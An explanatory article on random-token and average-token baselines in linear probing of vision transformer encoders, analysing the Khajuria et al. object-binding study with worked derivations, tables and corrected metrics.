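# Random-token and average-token baselines in probing studies of image encoders, and how to choose a chance-level control

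## Tokens, probes and the meaning of chance

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into vectors, lists of numbers that other programs use to classify the picture, find objects in it or describe it in words. A probing study investigates what those vectors represent. The experimenter freezes the encoder, collects its internal vectors for many images and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property from them, such as the category of an object. If the probe predicts well on images it wasn't trained on, the property can be read from the vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method as applied to language models, illustrates with an invented score of 87.8 that a probe's result can't be called high or low without something to compare it with.

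In a random-token baseline for image encoders, the experimenter trains and tests the same probe on a single vector picked at random from the whole image, instead of a vector that belongs to the object. How useful this baseline is depends on what a randomly picked vector already contains, which depends on how the encoder works.

### Patches, tokens and position

Most current encoders are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design by applying the transformer, an architecture built for text, to images with as few changes as possible. The network cuts an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. A trained linear map then turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector called a token,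 which has 768 numbers in the "Base" model and 1,024 in the "Large". Each of the model's layers (12 in Base, 24 in Large) changes the content of every token but not its place in the grid.

Attention, the operation that mixes tokens, ignores their order, so the encoder needs a separate code for position. The original design adds a learned vector to each token before the first layer, with a different vector for each place in the grid. Newer encoders such as DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, use rotary encoding. At every layer, they rotate the vectors that attention compares by angles that depend on the patch's row and column, and they add nothing to the tokens themselves.

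Probes can often recover a patch's position easily from its token. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) shuffled the patches of each image so that content gave no clue to location. In a Base-size encoder with learned position vectors, a probe on the tokens entering the third layer still identified the exact grid position, out of 196, with 99.7% accuracy. In rotary encoders, a few layers in, probes for row and column were 95–100% accurate on patches at the image border but only 14–56% accurate in the interior.

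### How a background token picks up object content

Tokens exchange information through self-attention. From each token $z_i$ the layer computes three vectors by trained linear maps: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The similarity between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ sets the weight with which the value of $j$ enters the update of $i$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i' = z_i + \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

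$d$ is the length of the queries and keys. Each token's weights are positive and sum to 1. A real layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs. It also rescales the tokens beforehand and afterwards passes each one separately through a small two-layer network. Only the attention step moves information between tokens.

Take an image with three patches: a dog, the grass beside it, and grass in a far corner. Give each token two coordinates, the first for the kind of animal and the second for grass, so that the dog token is $(1, 0)$ and both grass tokens are $(0, 1)$. Let the values equal the tokens, and let $d = 4$. Suppose the query of the corner token has a dot product of 1.4 with the dog's key and 0 with the other two. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 0.7, 0 and 0, and the exponentials are about 2, 1 and 1, so the weights come to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.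 The corner token becomes

$$(0,1) + 0.5\,(1,0) + 0.25\,(0,1) + 0.25\,(0,1) = (0.5,\ 1.5)$$

If a cat, whose token is $(-1, 0)$, replaces the dog and the weights stay the same, the corner token becomes $(-0.5, 1.5)$. The corner patch shows grass, but its token contains broadcast information, meaning information that came from another patch. A classifier that uses only the sign of the corner token's first coordinate can therefore tell dog images from cat images without error.

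The design of a vision transformer does not restrict attention to nearby tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image the attention weights reach. They found that some heads cover most of the image even in the lowest layers, and that most heads do so in the second half of the network.

Information from other patches can also reach a patch token indirectly, through the CLS token (short for "class"). Many encoders add this extra token, which has no patch of its own. It starts as a learned vector, identical for every image, and collects information from the patches as it passes through the layers. In the original design, its final state serves as the summary of the whole image. According to Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, most training methods apply their objective to the CLS token alone.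 A few apply it only to the patch tokens, and others train both with separate objectives. In nearly all of these encoders, the two kinds of token go through identical operations, so patch tokens also take in the CLS token's content.

In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) analyzed the effect of repeated intake of this kind in a simplified layer much like the one in the example. They assumed that the CLS token keeps a fixed direction and that every patch gives it an attention weight of at least $\varepsilon$ at every layer. Each layer then reduces the largest distance between any patch token and the CLS token, relative to the CLS token's length, to at most $1-\varepsilon/2$ times its previous value. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, at most 35% of the original distance remains after ten layers. Real encoders meet neither assumption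 exactly, so this figure illustrates a tendency and does not predict how similar a given model's tokens will be.

### Choosing what the probe receives

An encoder of this size outputs 196 patch tokens, but a probe usually takes a single vector. The readout is the rule for getting that vector from the encoder's output. It may use the CLS token, one patch token, or an average. Mean pooling averages all the patch tokens, $\bar{x} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i$. The choice between mean pooling and the CLS token matters little for classifying whole images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues first got very poor results from mean pooling, but found that the two worked about equally well once they corrected the learning rate.

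Mean pooling can greatly weaken the signal from a single object among many. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) show in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* that if a change to an object alters $M$ of the $N$ tokens, the pooled vector moves by only $M/N$ of the average change in those tokens. For an object on 10 of 196 patches, that is about 5%. They tested the effect on drawings of one small target shape among 10 to 50 distractors, with six possible combinations of colour and shape for the target. A probe scored a point only if it correctly classified both a scene and an edited twin with a different target, so guessing would succeed 2.8% of the time. With the same frozen encoder, probes scored at most 3.5% from mean-pooled tokens or the encoder's own summary vector, but 99.3% from the average of the tokens on the target. A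 low score can therefore result from how the tokens were read out, even when the encoder has captured the information.

Averaging over the target requires knowing where the target is. In photographs that knowledge comes from a segmentation mask, which marks every pixel belonging to one object. The usual source is COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) describe in *Microsoft COCO* and in which paid workers traced the objects one by one. Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, who decoded pairs of COCO objects from four kinds of token, shrank each mask to the size of the token grid and assigned the tokens under it to the object. The patch positions that the mask covers are the object's footprint, and the mean of the tokens there is the average object token:

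$$\bar{x}_{\text{obj}} = \frac{\sum_i m_i x_i}{\sum_i m_i}, \qquad m_i = 1 \text{ inside the footprint, } 0 \text{ outside}$$

Patches match the target region only roughly. Michalkiewicz and colleagues, for instance, count a patch as part of the target if it overlaps the target region at all. By that rule, an object 20 pixels square can touch nine 16-pixel patches and fill only 17% of their area, so most of the pixels these "object tokens" start from are background.

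COCO images are also crowded by design. Lin and colleagues searched for pairs such as "dog + car" to avoid pictures of single objects. The images contain an average of 3.5 categories and 7.7 objects, and only 10% contain a single category. Some categories rarely appear alone. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, counted 984 test images with both skis and a person and 9 with skis and no person. Guessing "person" for every test image with skis would therefore be right 99% of the time.

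### The linear probe

The standard probe is linear. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave it the form

$$f(h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the vector from the encoder, $W$ holds one row of weights per class, $b$ holds one offset per class, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ and leaves the encoder untouched. Alain and Bengio compared such probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

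The probe is kept this simple because a larger one might work out the answer by itself. Khajuria and colleagues use linear probes for this reason, since with a complex probe it is hard to tell whether a good score comes from the representation or from a relationship the probe has learned. However, a failure is less informative with a simple probe. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the consensus that a poor score shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the point where the experimenter took the vector. The property may still be present in another form or at another layer.

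### Two meanings of chance

Nominal chance is the accuracy of uniform guessing, $1/k$ for $k$ classes. The first COCO release has masks for 80 categories, so nominal chance for naming an object's category is 1.25%.

The majority-class rate is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Of the 886,000 objects with masks in the training and validation images of that release, nearly 270,000 are people, so a classifier that always outputs "person" is right about 30% of the time. A probe with 25% accuracy on the same objects would score twenty times nominal chance but still do worse than that classifier.

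Both figures apply to very large samples. On a test set of 100 items with two equally common classes, guessing usually scores between 40% and 60%. The range can be wider when the experimenter trains a classifier on little data. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide to work on brain scans, cites a demonstration by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached up to 70% accuracy on two-class problems with uninformative labels. A significance test that accounts for sample size deals with this problem, unlike a comparison with a fixed 50%.

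The majority-class rate is a minimum baseline, since reaching it requires no access to the encoder. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline for probes on text models. It also trains a classifier on the wording of the question alone, and counts only the probe's margin over the better of that classifier and the majority-class rate. Probes on image encoders need the same caution, because much can be guessed about an object even when the probed token carries no trace of it.

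### What else can raise the score

Suppose a probe receives one token from the footprint of a dog and outputs "dog". The experimenter would like to conclude that the token represents the dog because its patch shows part of the dog. Accuracy can rise above nominal chance without any such local content, for at least six reasons:

- Unequal class frequencies: the offsets $b$ alone are enough to reach the majority-class rate, whatever token the probe receives.
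- Objects that occur together: a token that represents a keyboard supports a good guess that there is a mouse in the picture, even if it holds no information about the mouse itself.
- Scene context: tiles and a worktop indicate a kitchen, and a kitchen narrows the likely objects to a short list.
- Broadcast information: attention may have copied the object's category into tokens elsewhere, as it did with the corner patch of grass. The probe then picks up real information about the object, but from a place where the object is not.
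- Patch position: kites tend to be high in a photograph and skis low, so a token's position code carries some information about category before the encoder has processed any content.
- The probe's own capacity to memorise: a probe with many weights can learn arbitrary pairings of tokens and labels, and these pay off in testing whenever near-copies of the training tokens turn up again. Control tasks, which swap the real labels for randomly assigned ones, measure how far this goes.

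## Decoding two objects from four kinds of token

Khajuria and colleagues tested whether image encoders represent the objects in a scene separately. If they do, the tokens over a dog should be useful for identifying the dog but of little use for identifying the couch under it. The study first appeared in 2024 and was revised in April 2025. It uses a random token as its baseline, and its published figures are detailed enough to work out what that baseline controls for.

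### Six sets of paired objects

The images come from COCO. Each contains one of two "primary" categories, which tend to be the main subject of the picture, and one of four "secondary" categories.

| Set | Images | Primary object | Secondary object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,414 | cat, dog | bench, chair, couch, bed |
| 2 | 5,042 | dining table, person | pizza, knife, cup, cake |
| 3 | 1,953 | train, bus | traffic light, bench, backpack, handbag |
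| 4 | 2,143 | TV, laptop | mouse, remote, keyboard, cell phone |
| 5 | 938 | microwave, oven | bottle, spoon, knife, cup |
| 6 | 3,738 | motorcycle, car | traffic light, handbag, backpack, bicycle |

Khajuria and colleagues left out any image with two categories of the same kind, such as a cat and a dog. Within each kind they preferred similar categories, so that a crude difference in colour or shape would not be enough to tell them apart. To keep a probe from guessing one object from the other, they then dropped images until all combinations of primary and secondary object were about equally common. Nominal chance is therefore 50% for the primary object, 25% for the secondary object and 12.5% for the combination.

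The balance may not be exact. The paper gives a total of 16,288 images, but the six sets add up to 16,228, and none of the six counts is a multiple of eight, as each would be if the eight combinations were equally common. The counts may date from before the balancing. *How structured are the representations in transformer-based vision encoders?* (Khajuria, Dias and Aru, 2024), the first version of the study, gives the same total and describes no balancing. It also reports higher accuracies. For BLIP, an encoder from a model that writes image captions, the average object token identified the primary object with 97% accuracy and the secondary object with 84%, compared with 92% and 81% in the revised version. One would expect such a drop if the earlier probes had made some use of co-occurrence, but other changes between the versions could also have caused it.

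Balancing the pairs does not change the rest of the scene. Trains run on rails and buses on roads, so a token over the rails can reveal the primary object in set 3 even if it contains no information from the train itself.

### Four readouts and a perceptron

Khajuria and colleagues took tokens from the output of every layer and compared four readouts:

- the CLS token
- the average object token
- a random object token, which is one token drawn from the object's footprint
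- a random token, drawn from the whole image, as the baseline.

The two object readouts need segmentation masks, which a deployed system would not have, so Michalkiewicz and colleagues include their average over the target's tokens only as an upper bound.

Separate probes used each object's tokens to predict that object's category, the other object's category, and the combination of the two. The probes trained on 80% of the images, with 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

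Each probe was a perceptron, one of the oldest linear classifiers. For two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, it goes through the training tokens one at a time and changes its weights only when it makes a mistake:

$$\text{if } y\,(w \cdot x + b) \le 0: \qquad w \leftarrow w + yx, \quad b \leftarrow b + y$$

Khajuria and colleagues kept scikit-learn's default settings for the *Perceptron* classifier. According to its documentation, these impose no penalty on large weights, allow up to 1,000 passes through the data and do not hold back any data to decide when to stop. When classes overlap, such a classifier never settles completely, and its final boundary depends partly on its most recent mistakes. This may explain some odd values in the results. In one analysis, the classifier identifies secondary objects from BLIP's CLS token with 60% accuracy at one layer, 25% at the next and 49% at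 the one after that.

The smallest set is also easy to memorise. Its training portion has about 750 images, and a token in a Base-size encoder has 768 numbers. A linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of 750 points in 768 dimensions, so only accuracy on new images is informative. All the figures below are accuracies on new images.

### What the probes recovered from BLIP

The most complete results are for the Base version of BLIP, which has 12 layers. The accuracies in this table are averages over the six sets.

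| What the probe predicts, and from which object's tokens | Layer | Random object | Average object | Random | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary, from its own tokens | first | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| | last | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Secondary, from its own tokens | first | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| | last | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Primary, from the secondary object's tokens | first | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
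| | last | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Secondary, from the primary object's tokens | first | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| | last | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Combination, from the primary object's tokens | first | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| | last | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Combination, from the secondary object's tokens | first | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| | last | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

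These values come from the paper's heat map, and some differ from those in its text. For example, for decoding the combination from average object tokens, the text gives 0.57 and 0.65, while the heat map gives 0.55 and 0.67 at the last layer. For decoding the other object, the text gives 0.89 and 0.65, while the heat map gives 0.85 and 0.59.

The CLS and random readouts do not depend on which object supplies the object tokens, so the heat map shows each of those results twice. The CLS values agree at all twelve layers, but the random values differ, presumably because Khajuria and colleagues drew new tokens for each half of the heat map. Over the twelve layers, the two sets of random values for single objects differ by 0.02 on average and by up to 0.06. A gap of 0.02 between two readouts could therefore result from the random choice of tokens alone, and the limited number of test images adds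 further uncertainty.

A probe identifies the primary object almost as well from the CLS token as from the average object token, but it does much worse on the secondary object, scoring 0.66 with the CLS token and 0.81 with the average object token. Even a single random token from the secondary object gives a better score than the CLS token, at 0.75. Khajuria and colleagues conclude that the CLS token captures the main objects of a scene at the expense of the others.

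### The effect of location

At the last layer, a probe on a random object token identifies the primary object with 84% accuracy, 34 points above nominal chance. A probe on a token from anywhere in the image is already 22 points above chance, so about two thirds of the 34-point gain can be had without knowing where the object is. For the secondary object, the share is about half.

The difference between the random object token and the random token isolates the effect of location, because both readouts supply one token of the same length, from the same images, to the same kind of probe. At BLIP's last layer, the difference is 0.12 for the primary object and 0.26 for the secondary object. This supports the claim that an object's own tokens contain more linearly decodable information about its category than tokens from the image at large. The extra information may come from the pixels in those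 patches, or attention may have brought it there from other parts of the object, and this comparison cannot distinguish between the two.

A random token's accuracy also rises with depth, from close to chance at the first layer to 0.72 for the primary object. This could happen because information about the object spreads across tokens, or because deeper layers better describe each patch's own content. For example, a deep layer may represent a patch of worktop as part of a kitchen, which helps to predict an oven, while the first layer represents little more than the patch's colour and texture.

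A further analysis of BLIP provides some evidence about what reaches the rest of the image. Khajuria and colleagues divided the images by whether a caption mentioned the object, using the three sets that had at least 400 images in both groups. For secondary objects at the last layer, the accuracies were:

| Secondary object | Random object | Average object | Random | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the caption | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
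| not in the caption | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

Decoding performance from a single token on the object drops only 5 points when the caption omits the object, while performance from a random token drops 16. This suggests that BLIP, whose training rewards good captions, spreads information about caption-worthy objects more widely across tokens. Object size could also explain this, because captions probably mention large objects more often and a random token is more likely to land on one. It is also unclear who wrote the captions. The paper describes model-generated captions, while Khajuria's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Scene understanding in human and computer vision*, which includes the same study, describes human-written ones.

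### The effect of averaging

The average object token outperforms the random object token at BLIP's last layer by 0.08 for the primary object and 0.06 for the secondary. Both tokens come from the same footprint, so the difference comes from pooling, which averages out variation between tokens, rather than from location.

The following derivation, which is not in the paper, gives the size of this effect. Let $s_i = w \cdot x_i$ be the score that a linear probe assigns to token $i$ of an object. Suppose that for objects of one class every score has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that the scores of any two tokens from the same object have correlation $\rho$. A linear probe's score for the average of $m$ tokens is the average of their scores. Its mean is still $\mu$, and its variance is

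$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{m^2}\left(m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

If the tokens vary independently, $\rho = 0$ and averaging ten of them cuts the variance to a tenth. If $\rho = 0.5$, averaging ten tokens cuts it only to 55% of its original value, and averaging more can never bring it below 50%. That 50% is the variation that all of an object's tokens share, such as the breed of a dog or the lighting in the room.

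If two classes have mean scores of $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, scores are normally distributed, and the probe separates the classes at zero, accuracy is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 0.84 corresponds to $\mu/\sigma \approx 0.99$, and 0.92 to about 1.41. The squared ratio of these values is 2.0, so at BLIP's last layer, averaging over the whole primary object helps about as much as having two independent tokens.

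At the first layer, where the accuracies are 0.60 and 0.73, the same calculation gives about six independent tokens. This estimate is rough, because it would range from four to nine if another draw moved the lower accuracy by 0.02 in either direction. For an object that covers 39 tokens, six independent tokens imply a correlation of about 0.14, and two imply about 0.49. This increase agrees with another observation by Khajuria and colleagues. They mapped the similarity between one chosen token and all the others in example images, and found that tokens from the same object became more alike in the upper layers. In the transformer version of CLIP, an encoder from a model that matches images with text, averaging added almost nothing. Probes for secondary objects scored 0.77 with the average object token and 0.76 with a random one.

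Subtracting the random-token accuracy from the average-object accuracy therefore mixes two effects. For BLIP's primary objects, the difference at the last layer is 0.20, of which 0.12 comes from location and 0.08 from pooling. At the first layer it is 0.23, of which 0.13 comes from pooling. An experimenter who reported only the average object token and the random token would attribute the whole difference to the object's location.

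A fair control for an average of $m$ object tokens is an average of $m$ off-object tokens. The study has no such readout, but the average token of the *other* object comes close, because it pools many tokens and almost all of them lie outside the object to be identified. The design balances the pairs, so the other object's category helps the probe little. At the last layer, a probe identifies the primary object from the secondary object's average token with an accuracy of 0.85. The primary object's own average token has an advantage of 0.07 over this control, compared with 0.20 over the single random token. For secondary objects, the same change of control reduces the advantage from 0.32 to 0.22.

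This substitute is imperfect. A keyboard and a laptop cover different numbers of tokens, and where two objects touch, the same patch can belong to both. The other object is also not typical background. A probe identifies the primary object with 77% accuracy from one token of the secondary object, compared with 72% from a random token, even though the random token sometimes lands on the primary object.

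Background tokens also differ from one another. Kumar and Jain (2026), in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, encoded the same pixels once within a full image and once within a crop, and measured how much each background token changed. They used four versions of DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without labels. At the layer with the greatest contrast, tokens 4 to 16 pixels from an object changed 32–67% more than tokens at least 64 pixels away. Part of this difference came from position, since objects in their photographs tended to be near the centre. When they compared tokens at the same place in the image, at the fifth of the 12 layers, the difference disappeared in the two standard versions. It was still 8% and 20% in the two versions with registers, which are extra tokens that, like the CLS token, don't correspond to a patch. The accuracy of an off-object average can therefore depend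 on its tokens' distance from the object and their position in the image.

### When a random token lands on the object

If the experimenter draws random tokens from the whole image, some of them fall on the object. The baseline then includes part of the effect it is meant to exclude. The correction below is again not in the paper. Let $f$ be the fraction of the image's tokens that the object covers, $a_{\text{on}}$ the accuracy for tokens on the object and $a_{\text{off}}$ the accuracy for all other tokens. The accuracy of the random-token baseline is approximately

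$$a_{\text{rand}} = f\,a_{\text{on}} + (1-f)\,a_{\text{off}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a_{\text{off}} = \frac{a_{\text{rand}} - f\,a_{\text{on}}}{1-f}$$

The paper does not report how much of the image its objects cover. If the primary object covers 20%, BLIP's last layer gives

$$a_{\text{off}} = \frac{0.72 - 0.2 \times 0.84}{0.8} = 0.69$$

The effect of location is then 0.15 rather than 0.12. In general, the correction divides the observed difference by $1-f$. The correction hardly matters for a cup or a remote control, but it does for a dining table that fills much of the picture. With a footprint of 10%, the off-object accuracy would be 0.71, and with 40% it would be 0.64.

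The result is approximate. The 0.84 comes from a probe trained only on object tokens, whereas the baseline probe was trained on a mixture and may be less accurate on object tokens. If its accuracy on those were 0.80, the off-object figure would be 0.70. Footprints also vary between images, and if large objects are easier to identify, a single average $f$ understates the contribution of hits. The off-object accuracy $a_{\text{off}}$ is also an average over very different tokens, including high-norm tokens that carry information about the whole image.

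It is also unclear whether the correction applies at all, because the random token is described in two ways. According to the paper, it can come from anywhere in the image. In the main text of the thesis, which contains the same heat map, Khajuria describes it as a background token, outside both objects, but a figure caption there repeats the paper's wording. If the main text of the thesis is right, 0.72 is already an off-object accuracy, and the effect of location is 0.12 without any correction. Under either description, tokens outside the primary object identify it far more often than guessing would.

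### Differences between encoders

Khajuria and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine encoders. Six came from models for images and text: two sizes of BLIP, three versions of CLIP (one a convolutional network), and FLAVA. The other three were a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photos, and DINO and DINOv2, which were trained without labels.

The location effect was smallest in the ImageNet classifier. At its last layer, accuracy at identifying the primary object was 88% from a random object token and 84% from a random token. If we again assume that the object covers 20% of the image, accuracy from off-object tokens would be 83%. Reporting only the 88% would be very misleading about how localised this encoder's information is. Khajuria and colleagues suggest that training on one label per image does not encourage an encoder to keep objects separate, while training it to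 match or write captions does.

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) provides related evidence from another ImageNet classifier. Covering background patches in the input barely affected its accuracy, yet the tokens at those patches correlated strongly with the CLS token. The paper attributes the correlation to information from the foreground spreading into the background during training.

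However, the size of the location effect depends on how one decodes the tokens. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) passed each patch token through the output stage that the model normally applies to its CLS token, without training a probe, and recorded the score for the correct category. In an ImageNet classifier of the same size, the average score was higher on the object than on the background in 98.4% of images. In a Base-size CLIP, this was true of only 2.0% of images.

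These results are compatible with the probing results because the two measure different things. A background token can have a lower score for "dog" than the dog's own tokens and still contain enough information to separate dogs from cats. A trained probe can use any direction in which the categories differ, including one that the model's output stage treats as evidence against the category. In CLIP, trained probes identified secondary objects better from a random object token (0.76) than from the CLS token (0.65). The location effect therefore depends on both the encoder and the decoder, so a control has to use the same decoder as the result it is compared with.

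Schaffer and colleagues also point out that in most classifiers of this type, the output stage uses only the CLS token, so the training loss does not depend on the last layer's patch tokens. They therefore took tokens from the layer before it. The 88% and 84% above come from the last layer and may not be typical of the whole encoder.

Khajuria and colleagues also compared a transformer with the convolutional version of CLIP. A convolutional network has no tokens, so they used the vector at each cell of its feature map. At the last layer, a probe on a random cell identified the primary object with 72% accuracy, compared with 84% for a random transformer token. For the secondary object, accuracy was 45% and 54%. They attribute the difference to information staying closer to its source in a convolutional network, because it can't travel freely across the image within one layer.

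That explanation needs two qualifications. First, the paper labels the transformer in this comparison only "ViT", the name it also uses for the ImageNet classifier, which also scored 84%. If the figures belong to that classifier, the compared encoders differ in training as well as architecture. Second, BLIP is also a transformer, but its random-token accuracy for the primary object is 72%, no higher than the convolutional network's, so an encoder with attention does not necessarily spread more of this information than one without it.

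### Two summary measures

Khajuria and colleagues condense the results for each layer into two numbers. They write $A_{sp}$ for the accuracy with which the secondary object's tokens identify the primary object, $A_{pp}$ for the accuracy of the primary object's own tokens, and so on. Using average object tokens, they define

$$M_1 = A_{ss}, \qquad M_2 = \frac{A_{sp}}{A_{pp}}$$

$M_1$ measures binding, meaning how well the secondary object's tokens identify that object. $M_2$ measures entanglement, meaning how much the secondary object's tokens reveal about the primary object, relative to what the primary object's own tokens reveal. A high $M_1$ and a low $M_2$ indicate well-separated objects.

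Neither measure takes chance into account. This can make $M_2$ misleading, because a probe that has learned nothing still scores 0.5 on a choice between two categories. If the secondary object's tokens contain no information about the primary object, and a probe on the primary object's own tokens reaches only 0.60 accuracy, $M_2$ is $0.5/0.6 = 0.83$, which suggests heavy entanglement where there is none. If the own-token accuracy rose to 1.0, $M_2$ would fall to 0.5 even though the separation had not changed. $M_2$ can't go below 0.5 unless a probe does worse than guessing.

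Subtracting chance from both terms solves this problem:

$$M_2' = \frac{A_{sp} - 0.5}{A_{pp} - 0.5}$$

This correction is not in the paper either. It changes the picture of BLIP considerably:

| BLIP layer | $A_{sp}$ | $A_{pp}$ | $M_2$ | $M_2'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 10th | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 12th | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

By the original measure, BLIP's objects are already strongly entangled at the first layer, and entanglement increases only slightly after that. With the correction, entanglement starts low and more than triples. The correction also makes the increase between the 10th and 12th layers clearer. Over those layers, the primary object becomes easier to decode from the secondary object's tokens, while the secondary object becomes slightly harder to decode from them, with $M_1$ falling from 0.84 to 0.81.

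The corrected ratio is less stable when $A_{pp}$ is close to chance. Adding 0.02 to $A_{sp}$ at the first layer would raise $M_2'$ from 0.26 to 0.35, but $M_2$ only from 0.77 to 0.79. The corrected ratio is still a comparison with guessing, so it doesn't separate information specific to the secondary object's tokens from information that an average of any other tokens would provide.

### A test with twenty categories

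Khajuria and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among two or four categories may be easy, and that a single distinguishing feature could be enough. They therefore also trained probes to choose among 20 categories, where nominal chance is 5%. They trained these probes on objects from 40,000 COCO images and tested them on 5,000 others. The 20 categories were meant to differ from those in the paired sets, but "handbag" appears in both.

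Across the nine encoders, $M_1$ had a correlation of 0.94 with the 20-category accuracy for objects that captions left out. It was also a fairly good guide to which layer to use. The layer with the highest $M_1$ was the best layer for those objects in four encoders, one layer away from the best in another four, and three layers away in the ImageNet classifier. The uncorrected $M_2$ had a correlation of 0.74 with the drop in accuracy from objects that captions mentioned to objects that they left out.

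These results make it unlikely that the ranking of encoders depends on the particular pairs of objects. They are weaker evidence about location, because the 20-category probes used only average and random object tokens. Without a random-token baseline, one can't tell how much of their accuracy a probe could have reached using a token from elsewhere in the image.

The paper also warns that the relative numbers are more reliable than the exact ones. Comparisons are easiest to interpret when the readouts contain equal numbers of tokens. BLIP's average object token outperforms a single random token by 0.20 on primary objects, but it outperforms the other object's average token by only about a third as much.

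## Why it matters which random token is drawn

A random-token baseline gives a single accuracy, but the tokens drawn for it can differ widely in the information they contain. Some of this variation comes from the encoder's training, and the rest occurs within a single image, where a few tokens can contain far more information about the whole image than their neighbours.

### Probing every token

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues compared single tokens in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), three years before the COCO experiment. They used a Base-size vision transformer with 32-pixel patches, which turns a 224-by-224-pixel image into 49 patch tokens. For each token position, they trained a separate linear probe to predict which of 1,000 ImageNet categories the image belonged to. They averaged the accuracy over all positions and repeated this at different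 layers.

Each probe had only ten training images per category. Raghu and colleagues fitted the weights by regularised least squares, which has an exact solution:

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Each row of $X$ is the token from one training image. The matching row of $Y$ has $+1$ for the image's category and $-1$ for every other category, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights.

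Raghu and colleagues compared two versions of the encoder. In the first, the classifier received only the CLS token during training. The second had no CLS token, and its classifier received the average of all patch tokens. Probes on single patch tokens did poorly in the first version, even at the last layers. In the second, they did well at the upper layers, and at the last layer one token was about as good as the average of all of them. Raghu and colleagues describe the tokens in those layers as "largely interchangeable".

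The training objective is a likely explanation. If the classifier receives the average, every patch token contributes directly to the prediction, so training pushes each one to represent the image's category. If it receives only the CLS token, the patch tokens can stay local. Two other measurements by Raghu and colleagues are consistent with this. When the classifier used the CLS token, late tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to the input patch at their own location, and this match was much weaker when it used the average. In encoders with a CLS token, the patch tokens also changed little in the second half of the network, while the CLS token changed most.

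The same baseline would therefore give a low score in one encoder and a near-maximum score in the other, although their architectures are nearly identical. In the second encoder, an object's own tokens could hardly outperform a random token at predicting the image's category. Averaging tokens would also add little, because their scores must be strongly correlated ($\rho$ close to 1 in the variance formula above).

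These results are averages over all positions, and each ImageNet image has a single label. They show how a typical token behaves but not how much the tokens within one image differ.

### Normal and high-norm tokens

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that the patch tokens of some encoders fall into two groups by norm, or vector length. In the largest version of DINOv2, most tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150 and were roughly ten times as long as the others.

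"Vision Transformers Need Registers" tests what normal and high-norm tokens contain by training logistic regression classifiers to predict an image's category from a single token, drawn at random from either its normal tokens or its high-norm ones. The paper does this for 14 datasets and also trains classifiers on the CLS token. The table gives the accuracy in percent for eight of the datasets.

| Dataset | Random normal token | Random high-norm token | CLS token |
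|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Cars | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| CUB (bird species) | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| Pets | 47.8 | 94.1 | 96.9 |
| Flowers | 59.5 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| ImageNet | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Places205 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1 | 99.3 | 99.4 |

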